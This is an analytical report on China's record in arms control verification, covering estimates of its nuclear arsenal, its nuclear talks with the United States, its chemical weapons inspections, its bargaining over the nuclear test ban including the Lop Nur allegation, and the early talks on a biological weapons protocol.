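| Weapon | Launchers | Main assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | About a third of the launchers have a nuclear role | 100 |
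| DF-5 silo missiles (older, long-range) | 23 | Twelve of them carry five warheads each | 71 |
| DF-31A/AG mobile long-range missile | 104 | One warhead each | 104 |
| DF-31B missile for the new silos | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will need | 150 |
| DF-41 mobile long-range missile | 28 | Three warheads each | 84 |
| JL-3 missile on six submarines | 72 | One warhead each | 72 |
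| H-6N bomber | 20 | An average of one warhead per aircraft | 20 |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | – | China has made some in advance | 19 |
| **Total** | | | **620** |

Small changes in these assumptions change the total. If each DF-41 carries one warhead, the total falls by 56. If half of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role, it rises by 50. The assumption about the new silos has the largest effect. The total would be 470 if China had made no warheads for them and about 790 if it had made one for each. The recent slowdown may therefore be real, or it may only reflect a cautious guess about how many warheads China has made for its silos.

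According to Kristensen and Korda, the United States and Russia still have about 83% of the world's usable warheads, and China has about 6%. But China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country. This lets Chinese officials cite warheads when they call their country weak and American officials cite launchers when they call it a threat.

### Why China is building more

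Zhang thinks China is sizing its nuclear force by the same standard it used in the 1980s, but against the United States instead of the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building up its force and stopped producing nuclear material. That force could do little to the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they settled the scale of a new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. They feared that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest. If Zhang is right, the size of the arsenal will depend heavily on what the United States builds.

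The halt in the 1980s is good evidence for this view because it shows that China has stopped before when it had enough. Many other specialists see wanting a survivable second strike as an important motive. But it may not be the only one, and Xi could want more than his predecessors did.

Zhao emphasises politics. In a Carnegie Endowment (2024) study, he asked whether China still held to its traditional, limited nuclear goals. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports his more recent argument that China's leaders believed their apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness, and hoped a larger arsenal would undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". An arsenal built to impress a rival has no natural stopping point, unlike one built for a second strike, because the rival can always build more.

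Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. Every nuclear-armed state restricts this kind of information, but the need to protect missiles does not easily explain secrecy this deep. Such secrecy fits better with the view that China is secretive partly because of how the party governs.

A more alarming view, common in Washington, is that China has changed its doctrine and may want to match the American arsenal, coerce its neighbours, or be able to fight a limited nuclear war. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of a Chinese military textbook and found that the later one no longer mentioned limits on China's nuclear forces. Cheng thinks China is probably considering more short-range nuclear weapons, which could deter the United States from using its own in a war over Taiwan. But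 Cheng doubts China is aiming for an arsenal as large as America's.

The best supported of these explanations is that China wants a survivable second strike, but most of the new weapons would also serve the other purposes. A force that can survive an American attack also impresses Washington and makes it riskier for the United States to defend Taiwan. The explanations would be easier to tell apart if China kept building long after its missiles could get through American defences, or if it deployed many short-range nuclear weapons and practised using them before an enemy had used its own. China could strengthen the innocent explanation by saying how many weapons it thinks are enough, but it has not done so.

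### What the 2025 white paper offers and demands

China argues in the white paper that nuclear transparency is voluntary and that openness about intentions matters most. As proof of China's openness, the State Council Information Office cites twelve earlier white papers on arms control and defence, six national reports on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms that China compiled with the other four powers. These documents explain policy or vocabulary, and none gives a warhead count.

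China gives notice of some missile tests, though these notices don't help anyone find its missiles. It has a formal agreement to notify Russia and notifies other countries voluntarily. It gave voluntary notice before its September 2024 launch into the Pacific, its first such test over the ocean in 44 years.

China wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" first, in a verifiable, irreversible and legally binding way. It says all nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but not what those conditions are or how far the others would have to cut. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), China has used the demand that others cut first to avoid serious talks. The demand is still reasonable on its face, since the United States and Russia each have several times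 as many warheads as China. China accepts that nuclear cuts need verification, although for now it asks for this only from countries with more weapons.

China and the United States also disagree about what to discuss. American officials want rules for managing crises, while Chinese officials prefer to talk about what causes them, which usually means American arms sales and military activity near China. Niu reports that some Chinese experts compare crisis rules to a seat belt that lets the United States drive more recklessly.

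This may be changing. In a 2025 article highlighted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Wu Riqiang, now at Tsinghua University, argued that China may be entering a "new era" in which it is confident its arsenal would survive an attack and can therefore safely discuss reducing nuclear risks. We would expect this change if China had been secretive mainly because it was weak.

### Talks with the United States

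In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing for a nuclear treaty that would limit China as well as Russia. China refused. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the Americans set out Chinese flags in front of empty seats. The following month Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that China would be happy to join if the United States first cut its arsenal to the size of China's, but that he knew this would not happen.

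Chinese and American officials held a consultation on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to follow it up. In July 2024 it suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. That same month it asked the nuclear powers for a treaty on no-first-use, so it was proposing a general pledge while refusing to discuss details with the United States, the country that mattered most to it.

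When New START expired in February 2026, President Trump believed he could bring Xi into a new agreement. Trump visited Beijing in May, but a week later Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement condemning American missile defence plans and "irresponsible" nuclear policy (Gulf Today, *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit*, 2026).

American and Chinese officials were also meeting quietly on the margins of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva's summary of a September report in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Americans pressed China about an alleged secret nuclear test, which China denied. The two sides also discussed reducing risks and new methods of verification, but not an arms control agreement.

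In October, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. According to the same CNN report, China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied this a few days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Such a proposal would have a precedent in the laboratory exchanges of 1995–98. Niu writes that China was willing to restart those exchanges if the United States agreed that they had been legal and useful to both sides, but that the United States was reluctant.

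On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their statement, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. In one they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in the other they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits or timetable.

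In *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, a *Newsweek* analysis published around the time of the summit, John Feng argued that China uses the promise of talks, and the threat to walk out of them, to win concessions on other matters. The 2024 suspension fits that description. But China had refused even to attend three-way talks in 2020, so agreeing to a three-way dialogue is a small but real change.

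The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that Xi also left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission is weak evidence that China has dropped the condition. In 2013 China alarmed foreign analysts by leaving no-first-use out of a defence white paper, but the policy had not changed. Trump's account also suggests that the condition still stands. On the morning of the summit he told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. SIPRI's figures imply that the United States has roughly 3,700 usable warheads, so even after such a cut it would have more than twice as many as China.

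## Chemical weapons: hundreds of inspections accepted

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited China's chemical plants more than 500 times. The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in April 1997, and its 193 members have promised never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. China has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear warheads, but its record under the convention is the strongest evidence against the view that it refuses verification on principle.

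### How the convention works

A ban on chemical weapons is hard to check because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers ingredients like thiodiglycol that industry was thought to need only in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

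Each member must declare any chemical weapons it holds, any factories that once made them, and every plant that handles more than a set amount of the listed chemicals. It must also declare larger plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. OPCW inspectors visit declared sites, including military ones, to check the declarations. They verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, ending with the American one in July 2023. They also visit the few laboratories where members may make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, for example to test gas masks.

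In its report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) gave the number of sites open to routine inspection worldwide and the number of visits it made. Dividing one by the other shows roughly how often a site can expect inspectors:

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
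| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Most of these visits are not very intrusive. Inspectors took samples on only six of the 200. They recorded no uncertainties about compliance, though in 108 cases they recommended that the country add information to its declaration.

Routine inspections cover only the sites a country has declared. To catch hidden factories, the convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including a military base. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

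The convention still gives the host some protection by letting it manage inspectors' access. The host can cover equipment, lock away papers, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms they choose. If it keeps something from them, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. For example, a missile factory accused of making nerve agent could put sheets over the missiles and let inspectors test the drains.

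Similar methods protect trade secrets at ordinary plants. The OPCW's database for identifying chemicals by mass spectrometry has about 4,700 entries. Inspectors can set their equipment to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, so a company does not have to reveal the other chemicals it uses.

No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. Managed access therefore has a long record in commercial plants but has never been tested in the hardest case, a military site whose owner is under suspicion.

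### Checking China's figures

According to China's State Council Information Office, China had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The office also says that China has declared more industrial sites, and received more inspections, than any other member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The OPCW's own count is very close. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* in November 2024, Fernando Arias said that inspectors had just completed their 500th industry inspection in China. It is quite plausible that they completed another eight by the end of December.

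Most of the other 193 inspections concern weapons that Japan abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. The OPCW had carried out 168 of these by September 2024 (OPCW, 2024). The remaining 25 or so would include later visits of the same kind and probably visits to China's one declared defence laboratory. About a quarter of the 701 inspections therefore mainly checked whether Japan was meeting its obligations. Japan has to pay for destroying the weapons, and it has missed four deadlines. By the end of 2024 it had destroyed about 118,600 of the 153,700 items that China had declared. China wants these inspections, so the 508 industrial ones are a better measure of what it will tolerate.

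Even 508 inspections is a modest number for a chemical industry as large as China's. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023), counted 1,390 Chinese sites above the threshold for inspection, or about 28% of the world total. Yet Arias put China's share of all industry inspections since 1997 at just "more than 10 percent". The gap must be partly due to the growth of Chinese industry over that period and partly to rules that spread inspections across countries. But even if every inspection had been at a different site, at least 882 of the 1,390 sites would never have been inspected.

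The figures show that China lets inspectors in when they ask, but the figures are much weaker evidence about whether it has hidden anything at a site it never declared.

### What China asked for

When China signed the convention on 13 January 1993, it attached a declaration that summarized its aims in the negotiations. China said that members should not abuse challenge inspections to harm another state's security in matters unrelated to chemical weapons, and that states that had abandoned chemical weapons abroad should destroy them. It also called on members to abolish export controls that went beyond the convention, a complaint aimed at the mostly Western countries that coordinate their own lists of restricted chemicals.

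China did well on the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China, since the convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them. It had to accept more risk on challenge inspections, because if the United States demanded one, China would find it very difficult to win enough council votes to stop it.

China's legislature approved the convention in 1996, but China did not formally ratify it until 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. The United States ratified on the same day. China seems to have waited until it was sure the United States would be bound too.

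By 2023 China's complaints were mostly about workload. In a position paper on industry verification, the People's Republic of China (2023) argued that reforms should place no extra burden on companies. It pointed out that one group of Schedule 2 chemicals, whose use has grown with demand for new flame retardants, now accounts for 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 sites, and asked for fewer repeat visits to the plants concerned. It also wanted the OPCW to spread inspections of ordinary chemical plants over more countries, give inspectors less discretion in judging what they found, and require member states' approval for any temporary measures its staff introduced.

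Most of these changes would mean fewer inspections in China or less freedom for the inspectors. But any country with more than a quarter of the world's sites might ask for much the same, and China did not ask to end any type of inspection. In 2019 it also published a free catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, which it had checked with the OPCW, to help companies work out what to declare. China is less worried about the burden of inspections when they involve Japanese weapons. In its 2023 report on implementation, it urged the OPCW to maintain its resources for verifying their destruction.

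### The Yinhe affair

In the summer of 1993, after China had signed the convention but before it took effect, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying two ingredients for poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship," Secretary of State Warren Christopher said, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*. China called the United States a "self-appointed international policeman".

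In ADST's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), American diplomats recall that China investigated the accusation and replied that the chemicals were not on board. The Americans did not believe this, because they had a cargo list from Singapore's customs service that included the container. The ship sailed on to Dammam in Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy* (1993) recounts that Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched all 600 containers there while American observers watched. The inspectors did not find the chemicals.

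China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages. The State Department would only call the affair "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*.

It is still unclear why the intelligence was wrong. Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme, told the Stanford University News Service that, according to sources in China, the chemicals had been on the original loading list, but Chinese customs stopped their export after China intercepted an American agent's report. If so, the Americans were right that a shipment had been planned but wrong that the chemicals were on board. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* mentions another possibility, that the crew threw the chemicals overboard. It also lists dealers whom the United States later sanctioned for supplying Iran with Chinese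 precursors, so the wider American worry had some basis. But James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, thought his government had looked incompetent.

At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* predicted that China might use the episode to dismiss later American accusations. Chinese commentators still bring it up as an example of American bullying, often alongside the 1999 American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. The episode gave China a concrete reason to distrust accusations based on intelligence it cannot examine, and to fear that a rival might abuse challenge inspections.

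The affair gave China no reason to distrust inspection itself, since a search with Saudi Arabia as the third party cleared China. China's later position is consistent with this. It wants investigations to follow agreed procedures and rest on "hard evidence", and it objects when the investigators' job is to assign blame.

In June 2018 China and 23 other members voted against a decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China then voted against the OPCW's budget for five years running because it included money for this work. Meier and Staack see these votes as support for Russia's efforts to protect Syria from the consequences of its attacks. That may well be the main reason, but China also has its own interest in keeping inspectors from assigning blame.

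### American doubts about China's compliance

China declared its former chemical weapons programme to the OPCW and dismantled it, and Meier and Staack describe China as a member in good standing. But the United States has said since 2021 that it cannot certify that China has met its obligations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024). This is a weaker charge than the U.S. finding that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria are in breach.

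American officials worry about drugs and natural poisons that could serve as weapons. The State Department reports that scientists at a Chinese military institute have shown interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and that other Chinese organisations have directed military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. It does not claim that China has made a weapon from any of these substances.

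China replied in 2023 that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. But it had opposed a 2021 decision by OPCW members that spraying such drugs is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the convention lets each country choose its own policing methods as long as the types and quantities of chemicals suit that purpose. The United States raised the subject again at the OPCW in November 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

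Routine inspections are unlikely to settle this dispute. Fentanyl is not on any of the three schedules, and a small research laboratory can do extensive work without making enough of any chemical to have to declare it. The United States could ask for a challenge inspection but prefers to try diplomacy first. Even a successful inspection might find only vials and notebooks that would look the same in a project to develop an antidote.

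### Why China could accept inspections here

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and New START was made for two countries with far larger arsenals than China's. The convention's inspectors work for an international body, the OPCW. China can object to particular inspectors and has a say in the OPCW's rules and budget.

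Staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been expensive for China. Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and they need assurances about the end use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals. These restrictions would have cost China more every year as it built what became the world's largest chemical industry.

The low military value of chemical weapons probably mattered most. China already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, so it gave up little by renouncing chemical ones. It also does not appear to have declared a stockpile when it joined. Eight members did. OPCW reports name seven of them, and the eighth, which insisted on anonymity, is widely understood to be South Korea. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, chemical inspections also reveal a lot about compliance and little that a rival could exploit. An inspector at a pesticide plant learns nothing that would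 help an enemy find a missile, whereas one at an AI data centre might come across military work.

China accepted all this in 1997, when it was far weaker than it is today, so weakness alone doesn't make it refuse inspectors. Neither does an inherited habit of secrecy, which should apply to factories as well as missiles. The record fits better with the view that one-party rule explains much of China's secrecy. Seventeen government bodies coordinate China's work on the convention, officials coach companies before inspectors arrive, and the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential. The party has therefore been able to prepare for almost every visit, and it has never had to admit inspectors to a place it had not declared.

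## The nuclear test ban: monitoring stations accepted, intrusive inspection resisted

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere and for any purpose. China took part throughout the negotiations in Geneva from 1994 to 1996 and signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. It now hosts sensors that report automatically to an international organisation in Vienna. But it bargained hard to limit when inspectors could enter a country, and thirty years later it still has not ratified the treaty.

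### How the treaty works

The Vienna body is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), and its main tool is a worldwide network of sensors. The CTBTO (2025) puts the full network at 321 stations, supported by 16 laboratories. In a history of the negotiations, Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, gives the planned number of each type:

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
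|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Shaking of the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | The same, as a supplement to the primary stations |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds from explosions in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the sea |

Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing compressional and shear waves, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake rocks slide past each other. But chemical explosives push outwards too, so the surest proof that an explosion was nuclear is the radioactive material that leaks from it.

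The monitoring stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the data with member states. The United States wanted the centre to do little analysis, but many poorer countries could not have interpreted the data that way. The negotiators agreed that the centre would filter the data and give countries some technical help, so that a state would not need American technology to judge whether another had cheated.

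The monitoring network's designers aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT), about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network can now identify explosions of about 500 tons, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

A member can request an on-site inspection if something looks suspicious. If the 51-member Executive Council approves, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres under managed access rules. No inspection can take place until the treaty is in force.

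### China's bargaining over inspections

The hardest question for China was what evidence a state would need to request an inspection. Its negotiator, Sha Zukang, set out the Chinese position in a June 1996 speech, summarised in the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996). Sha argued that requests should rest mainly on data from the shared monitoring network, because the treaty's own staff would calibrate and certify the equipment. He said national technical means (countries' own monitoring systems) should only supplement that data, since some countries had far better ones than others. China was "categorically against" inspections based on human intelligence (reports from spies).

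This is a version of the weaker-side argument. The United States could use its satellites and sensors to look for grounds to inspect sites all over China, while China had little ability to do the same in return. The *Yinhe* affair three years earlier had also shown China that American intelligence could be wrong. But China's position had a serious drawback, because a test too small for the shared network to identify might escape inspection even if another country had good evidence of it.

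China got part of what it wanted. The treaty lets a state base an inspection request on network data, national technical means or both. The state's own information must be technical, and the state must have obtained it in line with generally recognised principles of international law. These conditions are close to Sha's wording, and they rule out a request based on a spy's report alone.

China also wanted inspections to be hard to approve. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of the council, or 26 of 51 votes. China held out for more, and the negotiators settled on 30. A request for an inspection therefore fails if 22 members vote no or abstain, whereas stopping a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes 31 of 41 votes. China probably insisted on more protection under the test ban because its nuclear test site mattered far more to its security than any chemical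 plant.

The bargaining over sensors went more smoothly, though China wanted the network to include satellites that all the members would pay for, and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. It argued that these would make infrasound stations unnecessary. Only Pakistan supported the satellites, which most delegations thought far too expensive, and China eventually dropped the idea. China may have proposed them partly to slow the talks, but the proposal was consistent with what it said about national technical means, since shared satellites would have reduced the American advantage. China also opposed sensors for radioactive gases on grounds of cost, but gave way near the end of the talks.

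China objected most strongly to extra monitoring of Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. In January 1996 Russia proposed additional stations near the main test sites of the five nuclear powers. China replied that sensors already covered Lop Nur more closely than the global average and that verification should treat all countries equally. As Johnson recounts, the negotiators avoided the objection by moving a planned station in Kazakhstan closer to the Chinese border, which did not require China's explicit agreement.

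China's last big concession concerned "peaceful nuclear explosions", the use of nuclear devices for mining or large-scale excavation. The Soviet Union had carried out more than a hundred, and the United States had abandoned its programme in 1977. China argued that a populous country with few resources per head should not give up a promising technology. But such explosions can also teach a country about nuclear weapons. In the same June speech, Sha accepted a temporary ban. The final text lets a future conference consider allowing such explosions, but only if every member agrees, and a second conference would then have to amend the treaty by consensus. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the search for a face-saving formula and considers the chance of such an amendment remote.

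### Why China accepted the ban

China had conducted 45 nuclear tests, while the United States had conducted more than 1,000. A ban would therefore leave China knowing much less about how its warheads behaved and prevent it from catching up by testing.

One explanation for China's acceptance of the test ban is that it already had enough data for the small force it wanted. In October 1993 it promised to help conclude the treaty by 1996, but it kept testing during the talks. It last tested on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. The timing suggests that China wanted to finish a planned series first. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the Stanford security centre CISAC's summary of a study by the Chinese specialist Zou Yunhua, notes that China had by then "established an effective nuclear force for self-defense".

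The same summary puts more emphasis on reputation. In its account, China wanted to fit in with a world trend towards cooperation and arms cuts, and to have a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy. The account is flattering, but China's behaviour in the talks gives it some support, because China dropped its demands on satellites, radioactive gases and peaceful explosions, which almost no other country had backed.

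Other countries were also putting pressure on China. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely as part of a package that included a promise to finish the test ban by 1996. China tested a weapon soon afterwards, and by April 1996 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin were treating the need for China's agreement as the main obstacle to the ban. Refusing to sign would have angered many of the developing countries China claimed to speak for.

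The best explanation for when China became ready to stop testing is that it had enough test data. Concern for its reputation and pressure better explain why it signed a treaty that did not fully satisfy it. The ban also appealed to China militarily because it hindered the United States from developing new warheads. The sensors posed very little threat to China's deterrent, because a seismic station can detect a test but cannot count or locate missiles.

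### Signed but not ratified

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. China had insisted that every country able to conduct a nuclear test must join first, which gives each of them a veto. Nine of the 44 have still not ratified, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither.

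The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Soon afterwards Sha told the *China Daily* that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time", The Independent reported. In 2013 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the government had submitted the treaty to the legislature and that China would "never become the obstacle" to its entry into force. China has probably been waiting for the United States, as it did with the chemical weapons treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. In 2025 the United States said it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, so China can keep promising to ratify without having to follow through.

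China has also been slow to bring its monitoring stations into service. The CTBTO certified the first, at Lanzhou, in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty, and the CTBTO's *Remarkable progress* records four more certifications in 2017. The CTBTO did not certify the next, an infrasound station that had stood at Kunming since 2013, until August 2025.

According to the CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, six of China's 11 planned stations are certified and operating as part of the network: the seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou, the radionuclide stations at Beijing, Lanzhou and Guangzhou, and the infrasound station at Kunming. China has installed four auxiliary seismic stations that still await certification, and a second infrasound station is under construction in Beijing. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that certification had begun for the auxiliary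 stations at Xi'an and Sheshan. Across the whole network, the CTBTO (2026) had certified 293 of 321 stations (91%) by the end of 2025, compared with 55% in China.

A host country can also interrupt the data. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the US State Department accused China in 2020 of blocking access to its sensors. A CTBTO spokeswoman said at the time that transmissions had stopped in 2018 but had been uninterrupted since August 2019. China could not hide such a gap, because everyone who receives the data would see it.

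China has meanwhile helped the CTBTO prepare for inspections that the organization cannot yet carry out. It provided two radioactive-gas detectors for a large practice inspection in 2014 and has hosted workshops for inspectors. China objected to a rival being able to start an inspection too easily, never to inspection itself.

### The Lop Nur allegations

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments"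 the year before. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention any such testing.

The public evidence comes mainly from a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, apparently the one the negotiators moved closer to China in 1996. It is roughly 800 kilometres from Lop Nur, much nearer than any of China's own certified stations. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said Makanchi had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the test site, and that the signals pointed to a single explosion and did not look like mining or an earthquake.

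The monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), was more cautious. It said on 17 February that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", both far below the level of a 500-ton explosion, and that it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* notes that the coordinates were more than 100 kilometres from the former test site. That distance seems to count against the American claim, but NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could not determine the signal's location. NORSAR also found strong compressional waves, which would fit an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

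DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang discusses, estimated that decoupling in hard rock like that at Lop Nur could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) says the network's general detection threshold is too high to detect even a weapon-sized explosion concealed this way. The network can detect smaller explosions near known test sites, where analysts can compare new signals with old ones. A country trying to decouple a test also cannot be sure how well the method will work.

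If China did conduct such a test, it could have benefited. The Academy report found that explosions below 100 tons can help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced designs.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The timing is a reason to scrutinize the American claim, though it isn't evidence about what happened in 2020. China denied the test without explaining the seismic events. The public evidence shows that small seismic events occurred, but it is far from showing that a nuclear explosion caused them.

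The United States is trying to improve its ability to detect such tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear explosion, Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. An inspection might have settled the matter in 2020, but six years later that would be much harder, because xenon-133, one of the gases most useful to inspectors, disappears after about two weeks, as China's own experts pointed out during the negotiations.

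Permanent sensors close to Lop Nur would avoid that problem. But according to Yeaw's remarks in the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), China has refused in talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada test site. If so, China has kept to its 1996 position, when it accepted sensors as part of a worldwide network but resisted extra ones aimed at its own test site.

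## Biological and space weapons: treaties proposed with and without verification

China wants a binding treaty under which inspectors would check for biological weapons. It also wants a treaty banning weapons in space, but its draft includes no way to verify compliance. The United States has blocked both, so China has not had to comply with either.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

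The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that members were supposed to police one another. A country that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Western governments settled for this partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspections. The United States had also decided in 1969 to give up its own biological weapons whatever other countries did.

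The Soviet Union then built a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 people near one of its sites in Sverdlovsk fell ill with anthrax, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the site had been used for weapons work, but a few years later Russian diplomats again blamed tainted meat.

Even inspectors might have missed a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Ward, a few kilograms of an agent could kill thousands of people, and equipment that fits in one room could produce them. Almost all of that equipment has civilian uses. A state doesn't need a stockpile, because it can keep a starter culture and take over a vaccine plant when it wants a weapon. The convention's ban also depends on purpose, so an inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory may have found legal vaccine research.

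### China in the protocol talks

In 1994, members of the convention agreed to strengthen it by negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition. The talks began in January 1995. Under the plan, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. Staff of a new international organisation would make random "transparency visits" to declared sites, make "clarification visits" to settle doubts about a declaration, and carry out full investigations of suspected violations.

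China accepted that there would be visits but was wary of compulsory ones. The title of its 1999 working paper for the talks, *Clarification procedures and voluntary visit*, reflects its preference for voluntary visits. When a country was suspected of omitting a site from its declaration, China and Iran favoured consultation over a set procedure that could end in a compulsory visit.

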